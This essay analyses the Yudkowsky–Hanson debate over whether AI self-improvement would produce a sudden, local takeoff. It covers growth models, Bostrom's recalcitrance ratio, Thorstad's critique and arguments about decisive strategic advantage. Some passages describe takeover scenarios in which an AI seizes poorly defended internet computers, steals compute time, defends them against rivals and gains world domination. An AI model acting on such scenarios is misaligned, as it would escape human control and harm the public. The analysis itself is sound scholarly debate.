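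*Hard Takeoff* adds overhangs, or stocks of unused resources, to the argument. Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind. The AI then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement to its code takes effect on far more machines. The AI can take the first step without improving itself, as long as idle machines are within reach. Yudkowsky accepted in a later post that an AI already using much of the available hardware would have less to gain.

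In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts later reviewed the arguments for such a jump. It found none that justified thinking a large jump more likely for AGI than for technology in general, where such jumps are very rare, though it regarded the question as open.

### Folding the graph in on itself

Yudkowsky makes the argument for FOOM itself in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, from 1 December. He traces an achievement such as a bridge back to its causes. The engineer uses knowledge of gravity, which came from the methods of science, which came from human brains, which came from natural selection. People have improved their knowledge and their methods but have never been able to rewrite the brain. If someone asks an AI to design a better way of storing memories, and the AI stores its own memories in the old way, it can install the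 new method in itself. The last step in the chain then changes the mind that produced it.

He explains the effect with a bond that pays a fixed amount of interest each year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received after *t* years is

*y* = *mt*

and the graph is a straight line. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, income depends on how much has already accumulated:

d*y*/d*t* = *my*

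The solution, leaving out the starting amount, is the exponential curve *y* = e^(*mt*). The general method is to replace a process that gives *y* = *f*(*t*) under constant effort with one that follows d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*). Yudkowsky calls this folding the graph in on itself.

Yudkowsky argues in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post of 5 December, that a single improvement that helps with later work isn't enough for strong recursion. His example is a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys one bond that pays $500 a year, and thinks he has discovered compound interest. The bond only raises his total earnings after *t* years from 100,000*t* to 100,500*t*. To test for strong recursion, Yudkowsky would give the man some extra money and see whether his earning power rises.

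He applies the same test to Intel. If its engineers had received computers from ten years in the future, without the knowledge of how to build them, he guessed that chips would double in 17 months instead of 18. But suppose the engineers were themselves software running on the chips, with robots as fast as they were. Chips from six doublings ahead would then make them work 64 times faster. If computing power grows as e^*y*, where *y* is the amount of working time the engineers have experienced, then

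d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, so *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

which reaches infinity at the finite time *C*. This is the sum from his 1996 essay in another form, and he didn't think it realistic. Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said that it left out the usual items in even the simplest models of growth.

The step from here to FOOM goes as follows:

1. Natural selection, pushing at a roughly constant rate, improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace.
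2. Human brains, staying roughly constant, have improved knowledge and technology at an exponential pace or faster.
3. A self-improving AI would feed the results of this second process back into the brain that produces them.
4. If its improvements lead to too few new ones, it stops, like the compiler and Eurisko. If they lead to enough, it accelerates.
5. Only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would keep it between the two, at a speed that suits human beings.

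Yudkowsky called this last possibility the "soft-takeoff keyhole", and he thought that history came close to ruling it out.

He supported the first premise with the fossil record and anatomy. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the one before it, and a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times. He concluded that better brains didn't become drastically harder to find on the way to human level. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show this. Hanson has a point, because the conclusion depends on how much more able each species was than the last, and Yudkowsky had no measure of that.

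In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, posted on 3 December, Yudkowsky listed some futures that his argument rules out. An AI that its builders have put together by trial and error shouldn't improve itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. Programmers also shouldn't be able to keep pushing an AI smoothly past the smartest humans without it ever understanding its own workings and undergoing an intelligence explosion. He allowed that they might push one smoothly as far as average human ability, but considered this less likely and said that it would count against him to some degree. Large language models have since followed roughly that path.

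### How narrow is the keyhole?

A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that Yudkowsky's own equation, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, does not confine gradual growth to a narrow range of cases. The number *m* can have any value, and no threshold separates the fast values from the slow ones. *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a bondholder who earns 5% a year and reinvests four fifths of it. In that case *m* is 4% a year, and the money doubles about every 18 years without stopping or exploding.

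A runaway requires returns that rise faster than in proportion to *y*. This is easier to see with one more number in the equation:

d*y*/d*t* = *my*^*p*

When *p* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. When *p* is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last and *y* reaches infinity in a finite time. Below 1, each is longer. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year:

| *p* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
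|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | 75 years |
| 0.9 | 107% | 14 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 93% | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 | 71% | 3.3 years |

None of these is a FOOM, although two of them would reach infinity in finite time. With *p* at 1.1, each doubling takes at least a week until *y* has doubled 57 times. If the first doubling takes a day, however, all the times in the last column become days, and even the row with falling returns describes a hard takeoff. Over this range, the initial speed matters more than whether the growth is technically explosive. The wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* mentions another model that adds a parameter to the growth equation and finds continuous takeoff for a large range of its values.

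Yudkowsky had conceded in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that with less-than-proportional returns, the folded process would be slower than the original. That isn't quite right, and the error understates his own case. Folding *y* = √*t* gives *y* = *t*²/4, which soon overtakes the original. A loop with weak returns still speeds up growth, but it doesn't run away.

His second premise is weak because the number of researchers has grown, even if human brains have stayed constant. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky notes that the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet the world doesn't obviously seem to have changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspected that in many fields, exponentially growing investment was producing roughly constant progress. If so, a fixed team of researchers would achieve less each year, and an AI that used such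 diminishing gains to improve itself further need not cause an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky had said that real takeoffs would include so many jumps and bottlenecks that nobody could predict their course mathematically. Another reader asked how he could then call a slow course unlikely, rather than just say that he didn't know. Yudkowsky answered that predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the small region of space it must pass through to hit the Earth. Similarly, he thought an AI's speed could fall anywhere on an enormous scale, and the speeds that people can follow take up very little of it.

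The reply works in principle, since one can know that a target is small without knowing where the arrow will land. But while astronomers can calculate how an asteroid's possible paths are spread out, nobody could do this for AI. Suppose someone knows only that a takeoff will last between an hour and a thousand years, and considers every tenfold range equally likely. The chance that it lasts between one and thirty years is then about a fifth, which is too high to call the target small. The reader also pointed out that an AI's speed isn't a random draw, because humans do all the early work and would keep building its parts for some time afterwards, which ties the start of the process to human timescales.

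Yudkowsky's argument has some merit, because a single sufficiently fast stretch is enough for a FOOM, even if the rest of the climb is slow. If returns vary a great deal along the way, as he expected, the climb could contain such a stretch. How likely this is depends on how much returns vary, which can't be determined from the comparisons with the bond and the pile.

Hanson also challenged the inference in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*. He imagined a company that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all of them fall into a slow class, in which investors lose their million dollars, or a fast class, in which they earn billions. The company concludes that it is an excellent investment. Investors would rightly laugh, because very few million-dollar ventures ever earn billions, however many of the company's models predict that this one will. Yudkowsky agreed that the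 vast majority of AIs wouldn't take off. He answered that Microsoft and Google had taken off, so no universal law of diminishing returns forbade it, but this shows only that FOOM is possible, which Hanson hadn't denied.

### Are the ideas tested?

In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson complained more broadly that new theories are far too easy to invent. He wanted people to test ideas on familiar cases, where data is plentiful, before applying them to the distant future. Economists had spent decades checking their theories of growth against evidence and against one another, but no one had tested the ideas of cascades, recursion and optimization power in a comparable way.

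Yudkowsky replied in *Underconstrained Abstractions* that the same data often fit several theories that make different predictions. Moore's law, for example, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. One can describe this as growth per year, per dollar of investment, or per hour of thinking by engineers whose brains run at a fixed speed. All three descriptions fit the past, but their predictions would differ once engineers started to think faster, and data from ordinary engineers can't show which description to extend.

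He also asked Hanson which well-tested ideas would have let an observer foresee the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson admitted that some possible observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. When Hanson offered his own growth model as an example of a better approach, Yudkowsky objected that it included cheap artificial workers but no minds faster than a human's. He asked how many new assumptions could be added to a standard model before it, too, became untested.

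Yudkowsky has the better of this exchange on one point. Every forecast about machines that do research goes beyond the evidence, including a forecast that growth will look the way it usually does. But the objection still counts against his confidence. If several theories fit the past equally well, that is a reason to divide one's belief among them, and he had said that a pace people could follow was close to impossible. (Hanson's economic case, and his doubts that one project could outrun the world, are a separate matter.)

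### The question as returns on investment

By 2013 Yudkowsky was framing the problem in a way Hanson might have preferred. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* examines "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking an AI gets back when it spends thinking on making itself better at thinking. He describes three possible answers and labels them using *k*, the neutron multiplication factor in a nuclear pile.

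In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Each gain in performance might require exponentially more work, so that *w* units of thinking yield only log(*w*) units of improvement. Using natural logarithms, a million units of thinking yield about 14 units of improvement. If the AI reinvests those 14 units along with the original million, the yield rises by only about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. In this scenario, companies might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it isn't worth the price.

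In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. AI gradually takes over more of the work, and growth speeds up slowly enough that people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. The world economy poses a problem for the keyhole argument, because it reinvests its own output and yet has grown at a pace humans can follow for a very long time. Yudkowsky answered that nobody has yet been able to reinvest the proceeds in faster or better brains.

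In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short. The AI doesn't need to wait for new chip factories because it rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on existing machines.

The report then lists mixed evidence. A chess program's rating rises only steadily as its computing power grows exponentially. But much better software gave Deep Rybka 3 a rating about 500 points higher than that of Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, with roughly a fifth of the computing power. Intel's spending on research had grown exponentially, but more slowly than the power of its chips. Yudkowsky concluded that no single growth rule covers all these cases, and that people shouldn't pick a favourite case and declare AI to be like it. He wanted models of the underlying causes that would fit all the cases at once, for example by treating a chess program's gains from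 hardware separately from its gains from programmers' work.

In 2008 the question had been whether a folded curve must explode. Now it was about quantities that researchers might estimate, though Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could calculate them precisely. He still expected a hard takeoff, partly because a trend may not hold once the conditions that produced it change. He recalls asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil why a chart of computing power continued along the same curve past the point where a $1,000 computer equalled a billion human brains. Minds running a million times faster than ours would experience a year of thought every 31 seconds, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why they should still take a year and a half of calendar time to double the power of their chips.

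### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom put the same question into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought these arguments to a wide audience:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes, hours or days. He also defined a "crossover" point, after which most of the improvement comes from the system's own work.

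One of his examples starts with a system whose ability *I* doubles every 18 months under constant outside effort. For constant effort to have this result, recalcitrance must halve each time ability doubles. Let *I* = 1 be the crossover point, where the system contributes as much as all the outsiders together, and suppose that its contribution grows in proportion to its ability. The equation is then

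d*I*/d*t* = *a*(1 + *I*)*I*

where *a* is 0.0385 a month, the rate that gives an 18-month doubling without the system's help. The 1 in the bracket stands for the outsiders and the first *I* for the system. The last *I* comes from the falling recalcitrance. After crossover, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, the second 4.7 and the third 2.7. The system is a thousand times as able just before the end of month 18, when the equation reaches infinity.

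If recalcitrance instead stops falling at the crossover point, the last *I* disappears, growth is close to exponential, and a thousandfold gain takes about 13 years. If recalcitrance doubles with each doubling of ability, the same gain takes more than 2,000 years. Optimization power follows the same rule in all three cases, so almost all of the difference in speed comes from how recalcitrance changes. Even the first case would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms, though it would end very fast.

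The ratio therefore helps organise the question but does not itself provide a forecast. Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. A system might lack one crucial idea and improve suddenly once someone found it. An AI that learned to read well could quickly absorb whole libraries. There might be plenty of spare hardware. Each could produce a jump, but books and spare computers run out, and none of the three shows that improvement would keep getting easier over many rounds.

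### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad focused on this gap in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), which disputes the claim that self-improving systems will soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The claim requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time. This is a strong assumption, and Thorstad argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives nearly enough evidence for it.

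He also offers reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress may depend on many things at once, so the slowest to improve limits the overall pace. Physical limits on chips, energy and materials will eventually constrain progress. Large increases in computing power have tended to produce much smaller gains in what computers can do.

His best-known evidence comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. There were about twenty doublings in that period, so each needed only about 15% more research than the one before. Those diminishing returns would be too small to stop an explosion if the researchers were programs running on the chips, because each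 doubling would also double the rate of research. The next doubling would then take 1.15 ÷ 2, or about 58%, of the time. Starting from a two-year doubling, chip density in this calculation still reaches infinity, after about 4.7 years instead of the 4 in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay.

So ideas can become much harder to find without preventing an explosion, as long as the difficulty doesn't grow faster than the research effort. Economists have since built models of AI research around this comparison.

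Bottlenecks are a better objection. In the same example, if five months of every doubling go into building factories, and no amount of thinking can shorten that, then each doubling takes at least five months and a thousandfold gain takes over four years. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids the factories by having the AI improve its software on existing machines. Whether software alone can produce gains that large is a narrower question than the one he started with in 2008, and neither Thorstad's evidence about chips nor Yudkowsky's about brains settles it.

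Chalmers had noticed that growth looks different on different scales, which is a problem for the last of Thorstad's reasons. A chess rating rises steadily as computing power grows exponentially. But every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Neither scale measures how much better a program would be at research, which is the improvement an intelligence explosion depends on.

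### Where would it start?

Yudkowsky continued to argue that AI would pass quickly through the human range. After the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, he wrote that AIs had been about as good as the best human players for "a week in late January". This fits his view if one counts only the very top of the human range. Go programs had already played at the level of strong amateurs for several years, so passing through the whole range took much longer than a week.

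In September 2021, Yudkowsky was more specific about the threshold for FOOM in written comments to Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk. He thought von Neumann could very likely improve himself to superintelligence if he could read his own source code, run some of his thoughts at high speed and try out changes on copies of himself. Only the risk of damaging his own goals might make von Neumann hesitate. Yudkowsky thought people noticeably less clever might manage it too, and an AI made of parts that it could test separately might start from below human level. But he was highly confident only about systems well above von Neumann's level, and he became less sure the further below that level an AI was.

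He also distinguished runaway self-improvement from the large gains an AI might make because its builders gave it more computing power or longer training, which the word FOOM tends to conflate. He had no firm view about how fast the second kind of improvement would go. He suggested calling it a slide, to go with "the edge", Tallinn's name for the threshold of runaway self-improvement. The slide could carry an AI over the edge, but the two might also lie far apart. Tallinn doubted that the edge could be extremely sharp, since evolution had left the human genome balanced right on it.

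Yudkowsky admitted that AI in the 2010s had scaled up and become general much faster and earlier than he had argued in his debate with Hanson. He saw this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than his safest predictions. It also shifted much of the expected progress from self-improvement to the work of the AI's builders. The confident part of his forecast now applied to AI well above von Neumann's level, so an AI could match an ordinary or even a very good researcher without a FOOM and without proving him wrong.

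## Hanson's reply, and whether one project could outrun the world (2008–2019)

Hanson accepted much of Yudkowsky's picture. In *Setting the Stage*, from November 2008, he listed what they agreed on, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that some people should be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed about locality. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. They argued mostly about what it would take for a small group to get that far ahead of everyone else.

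### The company that takes over the world

Hanson had opened the debate on 12 November with an imaginary firm called UberTool. People use tools to make other tools, and sometimes the tools form a circle, in which A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A. UberTool has found an unusually good circle. It plans to spend millions improving these tools in secret, using each new version to improve the others, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers what would convince them, if they were venture capitalists, that the plan had even a tiny chance. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

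The next day Hanson named the person who had come closest to trying it. Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer, proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team made a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart never suggested that his team could take over the world. But he understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team that could quickly use each improvement to make the next.

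Hanson (2008) recounts in *Friendly Teams* that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The team's tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A firm that shuts itself away to protect its discoveries loses access to that community.

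Yudkowsky replied two weeks later that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. A word processor makes typing easier, but the hard part of writing happens in the brain, which the software can't change. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into using the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%. Engelbart's team also got nearly all of its technology from outside. If a group produces 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky concluded that a project could pull ahead of the world only if it did most of the work behind its own progress, and that an AI able to replace outside engineers could do this.

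This explains Engelbart's failure well and is close to Hanson's own explanation. But an AI project would also produce only a small share of the progress it uses at first. It would depend on outsiders, as Engelbart did, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't show that it could become self-sufficient before they caught up.

### Three growth modes and a forecast

Hanson also argued from the history of the world economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he used estimates of world output over two million years, most of them based on population estimates. Many researchers had fitted such data with a single curve whose growth rate keeps rising. The best such curve reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%. Hanson got a much better fit by treating history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each with its own doubling time.

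His preferred version combines the output of an old mode of growth, *x*, with that of a new one, *y*, as

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

If *a* is 1, the two add up. A larger *a* makes the switch from old to new more sudden, and an *a* close to 0 makes it very gradual. The best-fitting *a* was 2.4 for the start of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry it was 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm machinery.

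| What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If another transition brought a speed-up of the same size, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

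The series has 54 data points, but the forecast relies on only three changes of growth rate, one of which compares the size of animal brains with the output of human beings. The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of model. A plain sum of four exponential curves fits nearly as well as Hanson's preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and its forecasts for the next doubling time range from under three weeks to four years. When Hanson fitted both models to the data before 1900, the plain sum predicted 35-fold growth over the following century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold.

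The 6.3 years in the table is also much shorter than any doubling time the world economy has had. Hanson's model treats the move to industry as unfinished, so growth should still be rising towards that rate. In a popular version for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he used the observed doubling time of about 15 years and past speed-ups of 60 and 250 times, and forecast that the economy would soon double every week to month. But dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and about three weeks. His forecast requires a starting doubling time closer to 6.3 years. World output has since grown by roughly 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years, so growth has shown no sign of moving towards the faster rate.

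The predicted date is even less precise. The preferred model gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier mode the industrial one resembles. Hanson wrote in the abstract of a later version that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, which seems fair.

If Hanson was right about the speed, the change would be as fast as many people's idea of a hard takeoff, but the whole economy would go through it together, and no one firm would have to do better than the others. He expected the cause to be brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, made by scanning a brain in detail and simulating its cells. The IEEE Spectrum article points out that about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a cheap substitute for workers would affect every industry, unlike a breakthrough in manufacturing alone. A company could also copy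 a trained emulation in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a person.

Yudkowsky objected that output was the wrong thing to measure. If a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy than the old kind but is 20% better at hunting, it will replace the old kind. The same supply of prey will then feed fewer wolves, so their number will fall even though their design has improved. He also found it odd to forecast the same doubling time whether the next great invention was a self-improving superintelligence or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. Hanson replied that his forecast was an average over whatever might come next.

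Hanson then tested Yudkowsky's theory against the same history. Yudkowsky had written that progress enters a new epoch when something improves the process that does the designing, such as sex in evolution, or writing and science among humans. If so, writing and science should have caused the great accelerations. But Hanson thought it much more plausible that farming led to writing than the reverse, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He also doubted that scientific thinking alone had caused the industrial revolution, because it had appeared in many times and places without that effect. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't meant to make predictions of this kind. Hanson asked why anyone should worry that the next such change would cause an acceleration if the earlier ones had not.

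The wolf example shows that output can be a poor measure of how good a design is, but it leaves that question open. Yudkowsky had no better measure, so he couldn't check his theory against the record.

### Would the first mover's gains leak?

In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson argues that the groups that started each new mode of growth have gained less and less from being first. Early humans displaced their rivals. Farmers displaced many hunters, but less completely. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained rather little relative to the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe as a whole gained a great deal relative to everyone else.

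He gives three reasons. First, an insight that people can't share spreads only as its owners displace others, but a factory owner in Belgium could copy a British machine. Second, Britain traded with its neighbours, so they shared in its gains. Third, fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy, which leaves the leaders little time to outbreed the rest. At 25 years per generation, a farming economy took about 36 generations to double, while an industrial one takes less than one. Hanson admitted that this third reason depends on the length of a generation. It would fail for software that can copy itself in minutes.

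One reader objected that people can see how a farm or a steam engine works, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. The difference is real, but secrecy protects the code better than the ideas, which engineers take with them when they change jobs.

In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson listed things that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap grows if earlier wins help a firm win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if firms learn about one another's work, share technical standards, or buy parts from one another. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added some of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and whether only one side can use a resource. For example, an AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other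 AIs. The two men used much the same list but disagreed about how much each item would matter for AI.

Yudkowsky's main example of a winner that took everything was the human brain. In his imaginary dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008), two observers who have never seen intelligence before discuss early humans. The sceptical one argues that chimpanzees, as such close relatives, should trade ideas nearly as well as humans and will share in whatever humans achieve, but in reality chimpanzees got almost nothing.

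Hanson replied in the comments that useful genes can hardly cross from one species to another, so the improvements in human brains couldn't reach chimpanzees. Among humans, innovations spread by imitation and conversation as well as by conquest. He asked what would stop AI innovations from spreading too. Yudkowsky answered that a person can't install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons, even if AIs are trading them. Hanson pointed out that other AIs could, and asked why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon reach them and why an unfriendly AI would choose war over trade.

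Yudkowsky's comparison gives some reason to fear that humans as a group could end up like the chimpanzees, unable to use the improvements that everyone around them was exchanging. But it gives much less reason to think that one AI would outrun all the others. That would require an AI's discoveries to be as hard for other AIs to copy as human genes were for chimpanzees.

### Content or architecture?

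How easily AIs could share discoveries depends partly on what makes a mind capable. Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about this in September 1998. Hanson wrote on a mailing list that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, someone should be able to write them on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was plainly false, he thought the field must depend on many little insights that take years to learn. Yudkowsky replied by citing a new study by the biologist Allen Orr, who disputed the theory that evolution proceeds by many tiny mutations.

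In 2008 Hanson found support for his view in Cyc, which Douglas Lenat had started in 1984 after his work on Eurisko. Lenat had come to think that AI researchers overrated architecture, the overall design of a system, and that somebody eventually had to supply the content, so his staff entered common-sense facts by hand. According to IEEE Spectrum, Cyc held millions of them after 23 years. Hanson also favored content, but he still thought a kind of takeoff was possible. He thought Cyc might one day know enough to read. Since it would learn faster the more it knew, this could lead to a "rapid knowledge explosion", though he didn't expect one soon.

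Yudkowsky's story of the creatures that learn sums one special case at a time expresses the opposing view.

In June 2011 they debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. Before the debate, 45 members of the audience sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson. Hanson remarked that the result probably reflected little on him, since contrarians usually win such votes. He thought the disagreement depended on whether there were still powerful insights to find about the architecture of thinking in general, and on how large each one was. If a few large ones remained, and only a rebuilt mind could use them, the first AI to find one might find the next sooner than all the human researchers put together. He saw little evidence for insights of that size.

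Yudkowsky was also dismissive of large organisations. He said that, as far as he could tell, nothing happened when governments tried to develop AI, though he allowed that this might change. The essay *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* calls it puzzling that he thought a group as small as his own institute could reach human-level AI before Google or the US Department of Defense. The lack of results from governments up to 2011 was weak evidence for this, because small private groups hadn't built human-level AI either.

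Better evidence for simple designs came in 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from only the rules. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a simple architecture could quickly overtake knowledge people had built up over centuries. Hanson replied that Go was a single narrow task, and that general intelligence might still need many tools of this kind, each for its own task. Both points are reasonable. In Go, a program can generate perfect practice material by itself, which it can't do for medicine or politics.

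In 2019, Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning it mostly comes in many small pieces, and that citations to academic papers show the same pattern in every field. He saw nothing special in the AI boom of the time. He named evidence that could change his mind, such as single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or important differences in architecture between the brains of humans and other primates. The research he knew suggested that language and culture had come from several modest improvements instead.

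### From a lead to a singleton

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* turned the argument about locality into one about time. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. A project could use this advantage to create a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The singleton could be a tyranny, a democratic world government or an AI, and it need not be bad. Yudkowsky had similarly told Hanson in 2008 that an AI could be more powerful than everyone else and still leave people alone.

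Bostrom looked at the gaps between rivals in earlier races for strategic technology. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, Britain seven years after and China nineteen. Other gaps were only months long. If a takeoff lasted days, the leading project would probably finish before the next one began. If it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. If it lasted months or years, either outcome was possible. Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff was more likely than a slow one, so one project might well end up in control.

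The table shows how far ahead a project with a six-month lead would be when its rivals start on the same path, if its ability grows steadily. The last column also assumes that the project starts with 1% of the world's total ability, and that the rest of the world's ability hardly grows during those six months.

| Doubling time | Lead after six months | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 2% | 1% |
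| 1 year | 41% | 1.4% |
| 3 months | 4 times | 4% |
| 1 month | 64 times | 39% |
| 2 weeks | 8,192 times | 99% |

The leader is ahead of its rivals by the same amount of time in every row of the table. With a doubling time of a year, that lead puts it in the position of a company with a good product, but with a doubling time of two weeks, its rivals are irrelevant before they start.

A lead in ability also grows if progress accelerates, even when the gap in time stays the same. In Bostrom's example, a system's ability reaches infinity 18 months after its crossover point. If a rival follows the same curve six months behind, the leader is about 1.5 times as able as the rival when it reaches the crossover point. It is 2.3 times as able a year later, about 8 times five months after that, and almost 70 times three days before its ability becomes infinite.

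Hanson reviewed the book's argument in 2014 and complained that Bostrom had assumed what most needed defending. In Bostrom's scenario, a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources becomes better at improving software than the rest of the world put together. Hanson couldn't see what would give it such an advantage, since everyone else was already trying as hard as they could to innovate. If better software makes it easier to write more software, people outside the project should benefit nearly as much. Secrecy would stop rivals from building on the project's work, but it would also cut off the sales that pay for growth.

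He based this on his view that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks. That requires thousands of good modules, so he thought there was no one place where a project could improve it. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He compared Bostrom's readers to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges himself an industry and threatens the town square with it.

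The objection is strong against a small project that starts out no better than its rivals. It is weaker against a large project that already leads, because the arithmetic in the table requires only that the doubling time be short compared with the lead.

Hanson could also reply that the lead would shrink as growth sped up, whereas the table keeps it at six months. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he considered the possibility that a first mover's advantage lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time. If rivals always catch up within half a doubling time, the leader is never more than 41% ahead, whether a doubling takes 15 years or two weeks. This reply depends on whether imitation would speed up along with invention.

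The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo drew attention to this question in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's view that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for instance, would probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead becomes a lead of between three years and about four months, which is quite possible. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that some AI project would be able to gain a decisive advantage, even without a sudden jump.

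The weak point in Kokotajlo's argument is that no country ever had a 30-year lead over all its rivals. If imitation also ran 10 to 100 times faster, the four years between the American and Soviet bombs would shrink to between two weeks and five months, much less than the argument requires. For a lead to be decisive, copying has to speed up less than research. That could happen if AI systems did the research while imitation still depended on slow things such as engineers changing jobs, spies stealing files or companies building data centres.

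Even an overwhelming lead doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to rule the world. Bostrom thought that an AI might be less restrained, because governments have to worry about internal disagreements, disobedient soldiers and the cost of controlling conquered people. Hanson worried in 2008 that people who thought of the transition as a total war would find reasons not to cooperate. (Whether races make developers careless is a separate matter.)

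### Large language models as a test

Neither man's expectations from 2008 fit large language models very well. These systems learn first by predicting the next piece of text, then through further training on instructions and problems.

Hanson was right that capable AI would take a vast amount of content. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while Cyc's staff had spent decades entering millions of facts. He was also right that it would take a lot of money and people. The leading developers are large companies with paying customers, thousands of staff and data centres that cost many billions of dollars, and no basement project has come close to them.

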